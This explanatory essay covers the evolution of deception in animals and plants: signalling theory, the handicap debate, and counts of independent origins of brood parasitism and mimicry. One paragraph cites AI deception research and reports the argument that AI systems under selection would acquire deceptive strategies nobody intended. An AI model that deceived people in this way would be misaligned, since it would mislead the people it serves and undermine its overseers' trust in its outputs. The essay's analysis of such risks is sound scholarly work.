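# Whether deception, manipulation and self-deception evolved repeatedly, and what that implies for advanced AI

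## What biologists mean by deception, manipulation and self-deception

Orchids of the genus *Ophrys* grow flowers that resemble female bees. Male bees try to mate with the flowers and carry pollen from one to the next. Biologists call this deception, and they use the word for many other organisms too. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) collect some of the animal cases in *Deception*. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* flash the mating pattern of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Tufted capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when no predator is near, which distracts higher-ranking monkeys from food. Some harmless snakes have the coloured rings of venomous coral snakes, and certain fungi form false flowers that attract insects to their spores. Biologists think that many of these strategies arose independently, though they do not all agree on which cases count as deception.

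A human deceiver normally wants someone to believe something false. An orchid wants nothing and has no brain with which to plan fooling a bee, so in what sense can it deceive?

### Deception without intention

In the study of animal communication, a signal in the broad sense is a trait or act that evolved, or that an individual learned, because of its effect on those who perceive it. The sender produces the signal and the receiver responds to it. Functional deception is a signal that benefits its sender by causing a receiver to respond as if something false were true, whether or not anyone intends it. The orchid's flowers meet this definition. They look as they do because of their effect on male bees, which behave as though a female were present, and the plant benefits from the mistake.

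John Maynard Smith and David Harper define "signal" more strictly, and many biologists have adopted their definition. It requires that the receiver's response also evolved to fit the signal. A male bee's response evolved to fit female bees, so by this definition the orchid sends no signal. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, conclude that deception does not need signals. The disagreement is only about the word "signal", since both sides can still say that the orchid deceives the bee. Using the word in its broad sense avoids this disagreement.

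"False" also needs explaining, because a flash of light asserts nothing. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures the information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* by how far the signal shifts the probability of that state:

I(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [ P(*q* given *m*) / P(*q*) ]

Suppose a male firefly has a one in ten chance of finding a *Photinus* female in any given patch of grass, and the right flash raises that chance to eight in ten. The flash carries log₂(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits, of information about the presence of a female. If a *Photuris* predator produced the flash, the flash still carries 3 bits, but it has raised the probability of something untrue, which Skyrms calls misinformation.

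A signal can misinform without being deceptive. A capuchin that wrongly believes a predator is near, and calls, misinforms its group by mistake. We would separate error from deception in people by asking what the speaker intended, but nobody can ask a firefly, so most biologists look at whose interests the signal serves. Skyrms counts a misinforming signal as deceptive if signals of that type systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, who wrote a standard book on reliability and deceit in animal signals, require only that the sender benefit.

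Artiga and Paternotte prefer to distinguish deception from error by function, meaning the effect that explains why a trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, alarm calls exist because they were true often enough to be useful, and the capuchin's mistaken call is a failure of that system. The orchid resembles a bee because the resemblance misled bees, and neither explanation involves intention.

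They also object to defining deception by harm to the receiver or benefit to the sender. A bird that mistakes an insect for a twig may lose nothing if other prey is plentiful, yet the insect has deceived it. This objection succeeds, which is why functional deception, as defined above, doesn't require harm to the receiver. Their case against requiring a benefit to the sender is weaker. People do tell white lies that leave them somewhat worse off. For other species, though, Artiga and Paternotte admit that they found no real example of a deceiver that loses by deceiving, and they argue from invented ones. Requiring the sender to benefit therefore excludes some generous human lies but no known case in other species.

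### Manipulation and self-deception

Manipulation is changing another organism's behaviour to one's own benefit and against its interest, with or without a false signal. Parasites of the genus *Microphallus* spend part of their lives in amphipods, small shrimp-like crustaceans. An infected amphipod swims at the surface instead of the bottom, where it would be safer, and the predator that eats it becomes the parasite's next host. The parasite causes this by interfering directly with the amphipod's nervous system, not by sending a false signal. Philosophers similarly hold that someone who implants a false belief by tampering with your brain has wronged you but has not deceived you in the ordinary way.

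The two categories overlap. A *Photuris* female both deceives and manipulates the male she eats. The twig-like insect deceives a predator that loses nothing, which isn't manipulation, and *Microphallus* manipulates without deceiving.

Many biologists use "manipulation" much more loosely. *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, for instance, describes signallers in general as trying to manipulate receivers' responses. In that sense a truthful mating call is also manipulation, and claiming that manipulation evolved many times is hardly more than claiming that communication did. The claim is more informative in the narrower sense, where the receiver's behaviour goes against its own interest.

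Self-deception is holding a distorted representation of oneself or the world while more accurate information is available within the same individual. For example, a man might insist that his chest pains are indigestion but keep finding reasons to avoid the doctor. His excuses suggest that part of him has registered the more likely explanation. If he had no such information, he would merely be wrong. *Everybody Lies* (Šekrst, 2022) adopts the definition of the psychologist Robert Mitchell, who treats self-deception as ordinary deception in which the sender and receiver are the same organism.

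Showing self-deception takes much more evidence than showing that an orchid deceives bees, which a biologist can do by watching the bees. An investigator has to establish that the individual holds the distorted picture and also has the better information somewhere inside it. Šekrst remarks that most philosophers and psychologists who study self-deception have considered only humans.

### Why biologists disagree about camouflage

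A peppered moth on a tree trunk matches the bark, so a bird does not notice it. Biologists call this background matching, or crypsis. They use the term masquerade for a stick insect, which may sit in full view but which the bird takes for a twig.

Masquerade is easier to classify as deception than crypsis is. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (Rubin and Kawahara, 2023) describes an experiment in which domestic chicks encountered twig-like caterpillars in plain view on a blank background. Chicks that already knew twigs approached more slowly and handled the caterpillars more cautiously than chicks that did not. The experienced birds had evidently seen the caterpillars and misjudged what they were. Rubin and Kawahara leave crypsis out of their framework because it prevents the predator from detecting an object at all.

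Artiga and Paternotte take the other side. They call a trait deceptive if its function is to produce a false representation in the receiver by partly copying a model that would produce the same representation. The moth's wings copy bark and lead the bird to represent bark, so the moth deceives. Their definition excludes disruptive coloration, the patterns that break up an animal's outline, because these patterns copy nothing. They leave open whether transparent animals deceive.

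The main question is whether failing to notice something counts as being wrong about it. The bird that flies past the moth may falsely represent the bark as bare, or it may just lack a true representation of the moth. Many birds and mammals call when they find food, but sometimes an individual keeps quiet, which raises the same difficulty. In *Catch me if you can*, d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024) count withholding true information as deception, along with sending false information. By that standard, the moth seems to count too.

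Whether cryptic animals count as deceivers depends on how one defines deception, so observing nature won't settle it. They are so numerous that including them greatly increases the count of deceivers. The argument that deception evolved many times is therefore safer if it rests on cases like the orchid, in which the receiver visibly responds to something that is not there.

### Mitchell's four levels

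An orchid and a lying politician both deceive in the functional sense, but we can learn little about one from evidence about the other. In 1986, Mitchell proposed a scale that places them at different levels, each of which includes the features of the one below it. Courtland (2015) describes the scale in detail in *Detecting Animal Deception*.

- **Level one: fixed appearance.** The organism always looks or acts in the misleading way, and nothing that a receiver does can alter this during the organism's lifetime. The orchid belongs here.
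- **Level two: an inborn act with a trigger.** The rule is "do *p* given that *q* is the case". An anglerfish has a worm-like lure between its eyes and moves it only when prey is present. It does not learn to do so.
- **Level three: a learned act.** The animal repeats whatever has worked before. A dog may discover that people pet it more when it limps, and go on to limp with four sound legs.
- **Level four: a planned act aimed at another's beliefs.** The sender works out the deception beforehand, adjusts it to what the receiver is doing and has done in the past, and intends the receiver to believe something false.

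Levels three and four are the hardest to tell apart. The limping dog need not think its owner believes anything, and can treat the owner as a complicated object that produces petting under certain conditions. A level-four deceiver has to represent the owner as having beliefs and try to change them. The behaviour may look identical in both cases, so a single anecdote is not enough to tell them apart. The zoologist Heini Hediger described a captive gorilla that lured her keeper to the cage by acting as if her arm were stuck. Mitchell put her at level three, since she could have learned that the trick brought the keeper over. Šekrst points out that the story fits level four equally well, if the gorilla expected her keeper to believe that she was hurt.

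Mitchell later expanded the scale to six levels, but the original four are enough to show the different ways deception arises. At levels one and two, evolution produced the misleading trait. At level three, the individual learns the misleading behavior by trial and error, and at level four, it works the behavior out by thinking ahead. Šekrst finds examples of levels one and two among plants, fungi and bacteria as well as animals. Humans are the only species that nearly everyone would place at level four.

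### What "evolved repeatedly" claims

Natural selection can produce a deceptive flower without a designer. It requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit those differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring survive. Suppose that some orchids look or smell slightly more like a female bee than others do. More male bees visit them, their pollen travels further and they leave more seed, and the seedlings inherit the resemblance. After many generations, the whole population resembles female bees more closely than its ancestors did. Mitchell describes the same process at his first level, where the receivers' behaviour does not change any individual sender, but the more deceitful senders are better represented in later populations.

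Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. Birds and bats both have wings, but their last common ancestor had none. Bolas spiders lure male moths by imitating the scent of female moths, and some orchids lure bees in a similar way. The last common ancestor of spiders and orchids was a single-celled organism that had no scent lures, so the strategy must have arisen at least twice. Resemblance alone does not prove convergence, because two species can inherit a trait from a common ancestor, and microbes can also acquire genes from other organisms. For example, some disease-causing bacteria have proteins that imitate those of their hosts. Šekrst reports that bacteria probably acquired some of these proteins from other organisms, perhaps from a host, while those that copy only the surface of a host protein more likely evolved that shape independently.

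The claim that deception evolved repeatedly means that it arose independently many times, each time in a lineage whose ancestors lacked it. The number of origins can differ greatly from the number of species that deceive. Suppose a deceptive trait arose fifty separate times in a group of one million species, and each origin left twenty living species that have it. Fifty origins would be an impressive record of convergence, yet only one species in a thousand would have the trait. Conversely, a single origin may leave thousands of deceptive descendants, so a long list of deceptive species does not show how many times deception evolved. Nor does a large number of origins show that a trait was inevitable, because we would still need to know how many other lineages had the same opportunity and did not evolve it.

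Tactical deception is the use of an act from an animal's normal repertoire in a situation where it misleads another animal. It may be rare and yet have evolved more than once. d'Isa and colleagues call it rare and say that the reports come mainly from primates and corvids, the family of crows and jays. The two groups are only distantly related, which suggests that tactical deception evolved separately in each. It may be somewhat more common than reported, however, because such acts are brief and easy to miss.

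*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of deception by AI systems on theories of animal signalling. Like the biologists' definitions, it leaves out intention. Other authors go much further and conclude from the biological record that AI systems under selection would acquire the same strategies. If they are right, developers should expect deceptive systems even when nobody intended to build them.

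## When selection favours false signals: the game theory

A false signal benefits its sender only while receivers respond to it, and selection can favour receivers that ignore it. A bird that ignored a harmless butterfly's warning colours would eat more than a bird that heeded them. Biologists use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when false signals persist despite this pressure.

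In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs put this conflict at the centre of the subject by describing a signal as a way to get another animal to act for the sender's benefit. They expected signals to persuade and mislead rather than inform, whereas earlier biologists had mostly described communication as a cooperative exchange of information.

Six years later, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) gave receivers a larger part in *Animal signals*. An animal does better if it can predict what others will do, so selection makes it sensitive to small clues, such as the crouch before a leap. Krebs and Dawkins called this mind-reading. They argued that it exposes the animal to manipulation, because it gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". Receivers then evolve resistance, senders evolve stronger signals to overcome it, and signalling comes to take a lot of effort.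 When both parties benefit from the same outcome, receivers have no reason to resist, and Krebs and Dawkins predicted signals that take little effort, or "conspiratorial whispers", as Noble recounts in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*.

This describes an arms race but not how it ends. The result depends on how much each side stands to gain or lose.

### How much falsehood a receiver can tolerate

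Suppose that all senders produce the same signal, which is true of some and false of the rest. A receiver that cannot tell them apart must respond to every signal or ignore every one. Let *f* be the fraction of signals that are false. Responding to a true signal leaves the receiver better off by *B* than ignoring it would, and responding to a false one leaves it worse off by *C*. The average gain from responding is

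(1 − *f*) × *B* − *f* × *C*

Selection maintains the response while this is above zero, which means while

*f* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species gains protection from predators by resembling a harmful one. Suppose a bird gains 1 from eating a harmless mimic and loses 4 from eating the toxic model. The response here is to avoid insects with the shared pattern. Avoiding a model saves the bird 4, so *B* is 4, and avoiding a mimic loses it a meal worth 1, so *C* is 1. The bird should avoid the pattern until mimics exceed 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, of the insects that have it. If seven in ten are mimics, a bird that eats all ten gains 7 and loses 12. If nine in ten are mimics, it gains 9 and loses 4, so it does better by eating them than by avoiding them.

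So mimics can outnumber models by almost four to one and still be safe. If the model is more toxic, with a payoff of −9 to the bird, the limit rises to 90 per cent mimics. With the original model, a hungry bird, to which a mimic is worth 2, should start attacking at 67 per cent.

A mimic's success also depends on how common mimics are, which biologists call frequency dependence. When mimics are rare, almost every bird that tries the pattern gets a bad meal and avoids it afterwards. As mimics become more common, more birds have a good first experience and attack again. Above the limit, mimics lose their protection and their numbers fall until birds again do better to avoid the pattern. Frequency dependence therefore stops a false signal from taking over but also helps to preserve it, because the signal works best when rare. Real birds have to estimate the odds from experience, and one bad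 meal can make a bird avoid the pattern for a long time, which gives mimics more protection than calculated.

A male bee at an orchid faces very different stakes. If he ignores a real female, he loses a chance to reproduce, but if he visits a flower, he loses only a little time and energy. Suppose the benefit of a mating is 49 times the loss from a wasted visit. He should keep visiting anything that looks and smells like a female until more than 49 in 50 are flowers. A male that avoided every doubtful female would waste less effort but leave fewer offspring.

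A female *Photuris* firefly imitates the flash of a *Photinus* female and eats the males that answer. This is aggressive mimicry, resemblance that lets a predator or parasite approach or attract its victim. If a male loses four future matings by being eaten and gains one by finding a real female, answering benefits him on average only when fewer than 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, of the flashes are false. Deception that does its victims little harm can be much more common than deception that kills them.

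In each of these cases, receivers have a reason to respond that does not depend on the deceiver. Male bees have to find female bees whether or not there are orchids. Biologists call it perceptual exploitation when a sender uses a response that receivers already had for another reason. The receiver can escape only by learning or evolving to tell true signals from false ones, but this may also hurt the receiver, since a choosier male will reject some real females. The pressure to discriminate should be weaker on the bee than on the firefly, which loses much more when deceived.

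Deception is more fragile when nothing else keeps receivers responding to the signal. Shrikes, for example, warn one another of predators but sometimes give false alarms that scare other shrikes away from food. Shrikes that are fooled eat less and may raise fewer young, so if false alarms became common, selection should favour birds that ignored alarms (The New York Times, 2006). *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* models this process mathematically in plants that can warn their neighbours of an attack. False warnings initially benefit the sender because neighbouring competitors waste resources on defence. The neighbours then evolve to ignore warnings, and the false signals disappear. False signals could last only if they were rare enough that warnings were still worth heeding.

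### What keeps signals honest

If sender and receiver benefit from the same outcome, the sender has no reason to mislead. *Why not lie* describes an experiment in which pairs of blue jays played a signalling game. When the birds shared an interest, signallers were honest however large the penalty for signalling. When their interests conflicted, signallers deceived their partners if the penalty was small, and did so much less when it was large. The jays changed their behaviour within their own lifetimes, so the experiment shows that individuals respond to these incentives, but not that populations evolve the same way.

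Relatives have a reason to be honest because they share genes and so partly share interests. Individuals that meet repeatedly also have a reason, since a receiver that has been misled can ignore the sender next time. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* gives a model in which signals evolve between individuals with conflicting interests when those individuals interact repeatedly, even if signalling barely reduces the sender's fitness. The review *Reimagining pheromone signalling in the model nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* reports empirical support for honesty both between relatives and in repeated interactions.

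Some signals are hard to fake. Biologists generally assume that a toad's or stag's call reveals its size because the animal's anatomy limits how deep the call can be. They call such a signal an index. But calling a signal an index requires evidence, because small male green frogs lower their voices and sound bigger than they are. A receiver may also be able to test a signal, for instance by attacking a rival that threatens it. Testing is dangerous, but it becomes more worthwhile as bluffs become more common, which helps keep them rare.

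Bluffing can get an animal injured even when the signal itself takes no effort. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, describe a 1985 model by Magnus Enquist in which strong and weak animals compete for a resource. Before a fight, each can give one of two signals, neither of which directly reduces its fitness. A weak animal that gives the "strong" signal can scare off other weak animals, but it may have to fight a strong one. If the expected harm from injuries outweighs the expected gain from bluffing, weak animals do best to signal weakness.

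Receivers can also deter bluffing by punishing it. Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017) studied such punishment in a cooperative cichlid fish in *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*. But punishment need not eliminate deception. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* presents a model loosely based on paper wasps, with three ranks of animal. Middle-ranked animals can pretend to be high-ranking, which frightens opponents away, or low-ranking, which attracts weaker opponents that they can beat. Only extremely severe and prolonged punishment removed deception completely. Under moderate punishment, deception could persist as long as it was not too frequent.

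### The handicap principle and its critics

The best-known explanation of honest signals is the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. He argued that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden. In his view, a male that survives with such a tail must be strong, and if long tails were not burdensome, weak males would grow them too and females would stop paying attention to them. Zahavi later extended the principle to signals in general, arguing that wastefulness makes them reliable.

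Many biologists rejected Zahavi's handicap principle until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to prove it. In Grafen's model, males choose how much to display, and the same display reduces a low-quality male's fitness more than a high-quality male's. Honest display is then an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning a strategy, or mix of strategies, that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Better males display more, and females judge their quality correctly. Grafen concluded that he had vindicated Zahavi, and the handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation.

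Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model instead supports Zahavi's second proposal, made in 1977, that males adjust their displays to their own condition because the same display harms weak males more. This proposal does not require waste. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a long tail adds 10 to any male's fitness through extra matings, but reduced survival subtracts 2 from a strong male's fitness and 12 from a weak male's. A strong male gains 8 overall by growing a long tail and a weak male loses 2, so only strong males grow long tails.

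If growing a long tail did strong males no harm, weak males would still have a net loss from growing one, so the signal would remain honest without any handicap. If every male instead lost 8 by growing one, weak males would have a net gain of 2, just as strong males do, and tail length would no longer distinguish them. A handicap for honest males is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, which depends on whether a weak male would lose more than he gained by faking.

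Differences in what signallers gain can keep a signal honest, just as differences in what they lose by sending it can. If a hungry chick gains much more from a worm than a full chick does, begging may be worth the effort only for the hungry one, even if it tires both equally.

According to Penn and Számadó, Grafen found that honest signals must be costly because he assumed that signalling costs the lowest-quality males nothing. They say this excluded solutions in which signalling also costs better males nothing, or even benefits them. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* calculates the possible costs without that restriction, and finds that an honest signal can have any cost, including a negative one. Michael Spence had already made the central point in economics in the 1970s, when he showed that education can reveal an applicant's ability even if it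 teaches nothing useful, provided that it costs able applicants less.

The observations do not favour the original principle either. Chicks' begging has a low cost in most bird species that biologists have tested, according to Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013), though some studies of signalling have found high costs. The blue jay result, in which deception fell when signals became more costly, fits both explanations, because raising the cost of a signal also raises the cost of a false one.

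*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes an experiment with people that varied the cost of honest signals independently of whether low-quality senders faced a worse trade-off than high-quality ones. According to *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2023), honesty appeared whenever the trade-offs differed in this way, whether honest signals were costly, free or profitable. The result agrees with the mathematics, but Számadó, who was one of the experimenters, is a leading critic of the handicap principle, so a replication by others would be useful.

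Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Fraser (2012) argues that signals kept honest by costly punishment should count as costly signals, which other biologists deny. Under either definition, an observer can judge a signal's reliability by how much a faker would lose, not by how extravagant the signal looks.

Számadó and colleagues apply the same reasoning to dishonest signals, predicting deception when different kinds of sender face the same trade-off between a signal's drawbacks and its benefits. If an edible butterfly can grow a warning pattern as easily as a toxic butterfly can, and benefits as much from it, nothing on the sender's side keeps the pattern honest. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) develops this reasoning into a broader theory. It also applies to animals close to death, some of which increase their sexual displays. *Why are some animal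 and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research) explains that such an animal has little future to protect, so exaggeration becomes worthwhile.

This theory explains which senders can gain overall from a false signal, but explaining why receivers continue to respond still requires the limit on *f*. The paper setting out the theory also lists identifying the trade-offs in nature as future work. Until biologists measure them independently, it will be easy to infer a suitable trade-off after seeing whether a signal is honest.

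### How honest and dishonest senders coexist

Grafen soon gave up the idea that stable signals must be perfectly honest. In *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993), he and Rufus Johnstone argued that signals need only be honest "on average". If senders use several strategies, some can be dishonest without making the signal useless to receivers. They concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

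Számadó went further in 2000 with a model of aggressive encounters in which honest signalling and cheating coexist as a stable mixture. He maintains that signals need not be honest even on average. The calculation for the bird and the butterfly shows how a mostly false signal can survive if the receiver still benefits from heeding it. Even when 79 per cent of the butterflies with the warning pattern are mimics, the bird does better by avoiding them all.

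The same reasoning applies to bluffs within a species. Stomatopods, crustaceans that fight over burrows, threaten rivals by raising their powerful claws. A newly moulted male is soft-bodied and could not fight well, but he threatens anyway. A challenger that attacked him would probably win a burrow, while one that attacked a hard-shelled male could be badly hurt. As long as enough threats are real, the challenger does better to retreat. *When honesty and cheating pay off* lists similar bluffs in fiddler crabs and American goldfinches.

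*Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) explains in general terms how signals can be partly honest without greatly reducing the signaller's fitness. One version uses the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised to represent a parent and its young. A chick is either hungry or full, and only the chick knows which. It can beg, which reduces its fitness, or keep quiet. The parent then decides whether to feed it.

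*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) sets out the payoffs of the game. In an example with invented numbers, food is worth 0.8 to a hungry chick and 0.4 to a full one, and the parent loses 0.3 by giving it away. Because parent and chick share half their genes, each counts the other's gains and losses at half their value. The parent should therefore feed a chick only if the chick gains more than 0.6, so only if it is hungry. A full chick would still like the food, because it gains 0.4 and counts the parent's loss as only 0.15, for a net gain of 0.25.

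If a chick loses at least 0.25 by begging, full chicks keep quiet and begging can be completely honest. Suppose instead that it loses only 0.1, and that one chick in four is hungry. If parents fed every chick that begged, all the full chicks would beg too. Begging would then reveal nothing, and parents would do better to feed nobody. If parents feed nobody, chicks gain nothing by begging. If no chick begs, parents still do best to feed nobody, because the average chick would gain only 0.5 from food, less than the 0.6 needed to justify giving it away. Silence is therefore one stable outcome. Begging can last only if some but not all full chicks beg, and parents feed only some of the chicks that beg.

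In the stable mixture, all the hungry chicks beg, and so does one in three of the full ones. Out of twelve chicks, three are hungry and beg, and three of the nine full chicks also beg, so half of the begging is false. A begging chick gains 0.6 from food on average, which is the parent's break-even point, so parents do equally well whether they feed it or not. If they feed 40 per cent of begging chicks, a full chick that begs can expect to gain 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1, from food, the same amount it loses by begging. Full chicks therefore do equally well whether they beg or not, and neither side can improve by changing.

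Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium. Begging still carries information, since it raises the probability that a chick is hungry from one in four to one in two, or 1 bit on Skyrms's measure. Raising the cost of begging makes parents more responsive, but doesn't reduce false begging until the cost is high enough to make complete honesty possible. If the cost doubles to 0.2, for example, full chicks beg at the same rate, but parents feed 80 per cent of begging chicks instead of 40 per cent.

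Evolution may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which complete honesty was possible, and simulated evolution from 1,000 random starting populations in each. In almost half of the games, very few starting populations became completely honest. Partial honesty evolved much more readily in a similar set of games where signalling reduced fitness less. When chicks could use either a signal that reduced their fitness a lot or one that reduced it only a little, partial honesty was more likely to evolve than complete honesty in the great majority of games.

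These simulations do not show that partial honesty is common in nature. They compare it with only one form of honesty, allow only two levels of hunger, and leave out mutation and chance. The theory is also hard to test on real animals. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents sometimes ignore begging chicks for up to 20 minutes before feeding them. The parents might be showing the partial distrust that the model predicts, or they might be waiting for the food to digest enough to be regurgitated.

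Most of these models have one sender and one receiver, but many animals signal to several receivers at once. *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006) shows that deception can be stable when a signal reaches more than one kind of listener. A male frog's mating call attracts females, but it also attracts rival males that try to intercept them. Sometimes the caller attacks whoever approaches. This drives off rivals, though he occasionally loses a mate, and females still do better by trusting the call than by ignoring it. A signal that is unreliable for one audience can therefore benefit the sender through its effect on another. The equations can represent either evolution over generations or individuals learning which behaviour works best. When the model was published, Reeve cautioned that it still needed detailed experimental tests.

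### When theory predicts deception and when it predicts honesty

When interests conflict, honest communication is not the only alternative to deception. If false signals become too common and receivers cannot tell them apart from true ones, receivers may stop responding altogether. Theory predicts that deception will persist under the following conditions:

- The sender benefits from a response that the receiver would withhold if it had accurate information.
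- Receivers still gain on average by responding, so the fraction of false signals stays below *B*/(*B* + *C*). They can tolerate most falsehood when missing a true signal is much worse than responding to a false one.
- A false signal brings the sender at least as much as it costs, including the cost of any punishment.
- Receivers cannot easily distinguish false signals from true ones, or lose more by checking than they save.

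Several listeners with different interests, or a sender with little future to lose, can make deception more likely but are not required for it.

Theory predicts honesty if any of these conditions is strong enough:

- Sender and receiver benefit from the same outcome. Kinship helps, but as the begging chicks show, it does not always align interests completely.
- The two meet repeatedly, and receivers stop responding to senders that have misled them.
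- Faking costs a dishonest sender more than it brings in, because of its condition, the risk of a fight or punishment by others.
- Physical limits prevent the sender from producing the false signal, or receivers can check it cheaply and reliably.

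## How often deception has evolved: counts of independent origins

Biologists work out how many times a trait has evolved by drawing a group's family tree and counting the branches on which the trait first appeared. Game theory can't provide this count for false signals, though it can show that one would persist once it existed. The most thorough counts are for brood parasites such as cuckoos, which leave their young for another animal to raise or provision.

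### How biologists infer origins and losses

To count independent origins, biologists first build an evolutionary tree. They compare the same stretches of DNA in many species and group together the species that share changes the others lack. They then use fossils of known age to date the points where branches split. In *Genomic resources for comparative analyses of obligate avian brood parasitism* (2025), Carroll, Ricemeyer and colleagues built such a tree for 52 bird species from 4,491 stretches of DNA and six fossil dates.

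Next, biologists mark which living species have the trait and infer whether their ancestors had it. The simplest rule for this is parsimony, which is to choose the history with the fewest changes. Suppose that A and B are sister species, C and D are sister species, and the two pairs are each other's closest relatives. A and C deceive, while B, D and a more distant relative, E, do not. Deception may have arisen separately in A and C, which takes two changes. Or it may have arisen once, in the ancestor of the two pairs, and then been lost separately in B and D, which takes three. Parsimony therefore favours two origins.

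Parsimony treats gains and losses as equally easy, but a complicated trait may be much easier to lose than to evolve. Suppose a lineage has a 1 per cent chance of gaining the trait on any branch and a 20 per cent chance of losing it. Multiplying the probabilities along all eight branches of this small tree gives about 0.00009 for two origins and 0.00016 for one origin followed by two losses. The single-origin history is 1.7 times as probable, even though it requires three changes instead of two.

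Methods based on likelihood do this calculation for a whole tree, and allow for the fact that a trait has more time to change on a long branch than on a short one. If lineages gain a trait at rate *g* and lose it at rate *l*, the probability that a lineage without the trait will have it after time *t* is

*g* / (*g* + *l*) × (1 − e^(−(*g* + *l*)*t*))

On a short branch this is close to *g* × *t*. On a very long one it levels off at *g*/(*g* + *l*), because the lineage may have gained and lost the trait several times by then. A computer program searches for the values of *g* and *l* that make the traits of the living species most probable, and uses them to estimate the state of each ancestor. In stochastic character mapping, the program then draws many complete histories at random, in proportion to their probability. *Ecological uncertainty favours the diversification of host use in avian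 brood parasites* (Antonson, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2020) includes a map of this kind for birds, which shows seven separate origins of obligate brood parasitism, in which a species never raises its own young.

These methods can place an origin on a branch of the evolutionary tree but can't pinpoint when it happened along that branch, so Carroll and colleagues give each origin a range of dates. The two cowbird species in their tree are both parasites, and their last common ancestor, which lived 1.6 million years ago, was presumably a parasite too. The last ancestor that cowbirds shared with their closest relatives that care for their own young lived 4.5 million years ago and presumably was not a parasite. Cowbirds therefore became parasites between 1.6 and 4.5 million years ago. The same reasoning gives ranges of 13.7 to 16.8 million years ago for the parasitic finches, 10.4 to 29.2 million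 for the honeyguides and 15.3 to 34.5 million for one lineage of cuckoos.

Carroll and colleagues had only one species from each of the other three lineages, so they could estimate only a maximum age for each: 14.3 million years for the black-headed duck, 17.8 million for the *Clamator* cuckoos and 30.5 million for the large group that includes the common cuckoo. Their summary puts two of the cuckoo origins at over 30 million years ago, but both figures are upper limits, and the true dates could be much more recent.

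A different evolutionary tree can also change the conclusions. The review *Beyond genes‐for‐behaviour* describes an early analysis which suggested that cuckoos became parasites to reduce the demands of reproduction that came with migration and a change of diet. A later analysis with an improved tree suggested that parasitism came before migration. The number of origins has changed less than the order of events. Dearborn and colleagues (2009) already gave the number as "probably 7", citing work from 2002. Carroll and colleagues took the same seven origins from earlier work and used DNA data to date them, but did not recount them.

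### The counts

In the widest survey of brood parasitism, *Evolutionary origins and patterns of diversification in animal brood parasitism*, Sless, Danforth and Searle (2023) searched the literature on the whole animal kingdom and found 59 independent origins, 49 of them in insects, seven in birds and three in fish. Insects make up over 98 per cent of brood-parasitic species, and some of the insect lineages are more than 100 million years old. Many of the insect origins are in bees, where Sless, Searle and Danforth (2022), in *Genome of the bee Holcopasites calliopsidis*, put the number at 20 or more.

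Their survey of animals leaves out social parasites, which exploit the colonies of ants, bees and wasps. Some ant species have almost or entirely stopped producing workers, and their queens live in the colonies of another species, whose workers raise the parasites' young. *Multi-queen breeding is associated with the origin of inquiline social parasitism* (Dahan and Rabeling, 2022) reports that this way of life arose at least 40 times, in 25 genera of ants. *Social parasitism and the molecular basis of phenotypic evolution* (Cini, Patalano and colleagues, 2015) reports that social parasites arose at least 12 times in bees and three times in wasps.

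Botanists have mostly counted the plant families and genera that contain deceptive flowers. *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* (Francisco and Ascensão, 2024) cites earlier surveys that found deceptive pollination in at least 32 families of flowering plants. Most deceptive orchids look or smell like flowers that offer food. Sexual deception, in which male insects respond to a flower as if it were a female, occurs in at least 22 orchid genera. Outside the orchids, botanists know of it in one iris and one daisy.

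Many small animals look like ants, which predators tend to avoid because ants taste bad or fight back. *Batesian Mimicry Converges toward Inaccuracy in Myrmecomorphic Spiders* (Kelly, Derkarabetian and colleagues, 2025) lists ant mimics in at least 16 families and 85 genera of spiders. Maruyama and Parker (2017) found that an ant-like body had evolved at least 12 times within a single subfamily of rove beetles, among species that live with army ants.

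| Trait | Group | Independent origins | Species | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligate brood parasitism | Birds | 7 | about 100 | Carroll and colleagues, 2025 |
| Obligate brood parasitism | Bees | at least 20 | over 2,700 | Sless and colleagues, 2022 |
| Obligate brood parasitism | All animals | 59 | not given | Sless and colleagues, 2023 |
| Social parasitism without workers | Ants | at least 40 | 96 | Dahan and Rabeling, 2022 |
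| Social parasitism | Bees | at least 12 | not given | Cini and colleagues, 2015 |
| Social parasitism | Wasps | 3 | not given | Cini and colleagues, 2015 |
| Ant-like body | Rove beetles living with army ants | at least 12 | not given | Maruyama and Parker, 2017 |
| Ant mimicry | Spiders | no count; 16 families, 85 genera | not given | Kelly and colleagues, 2025 |
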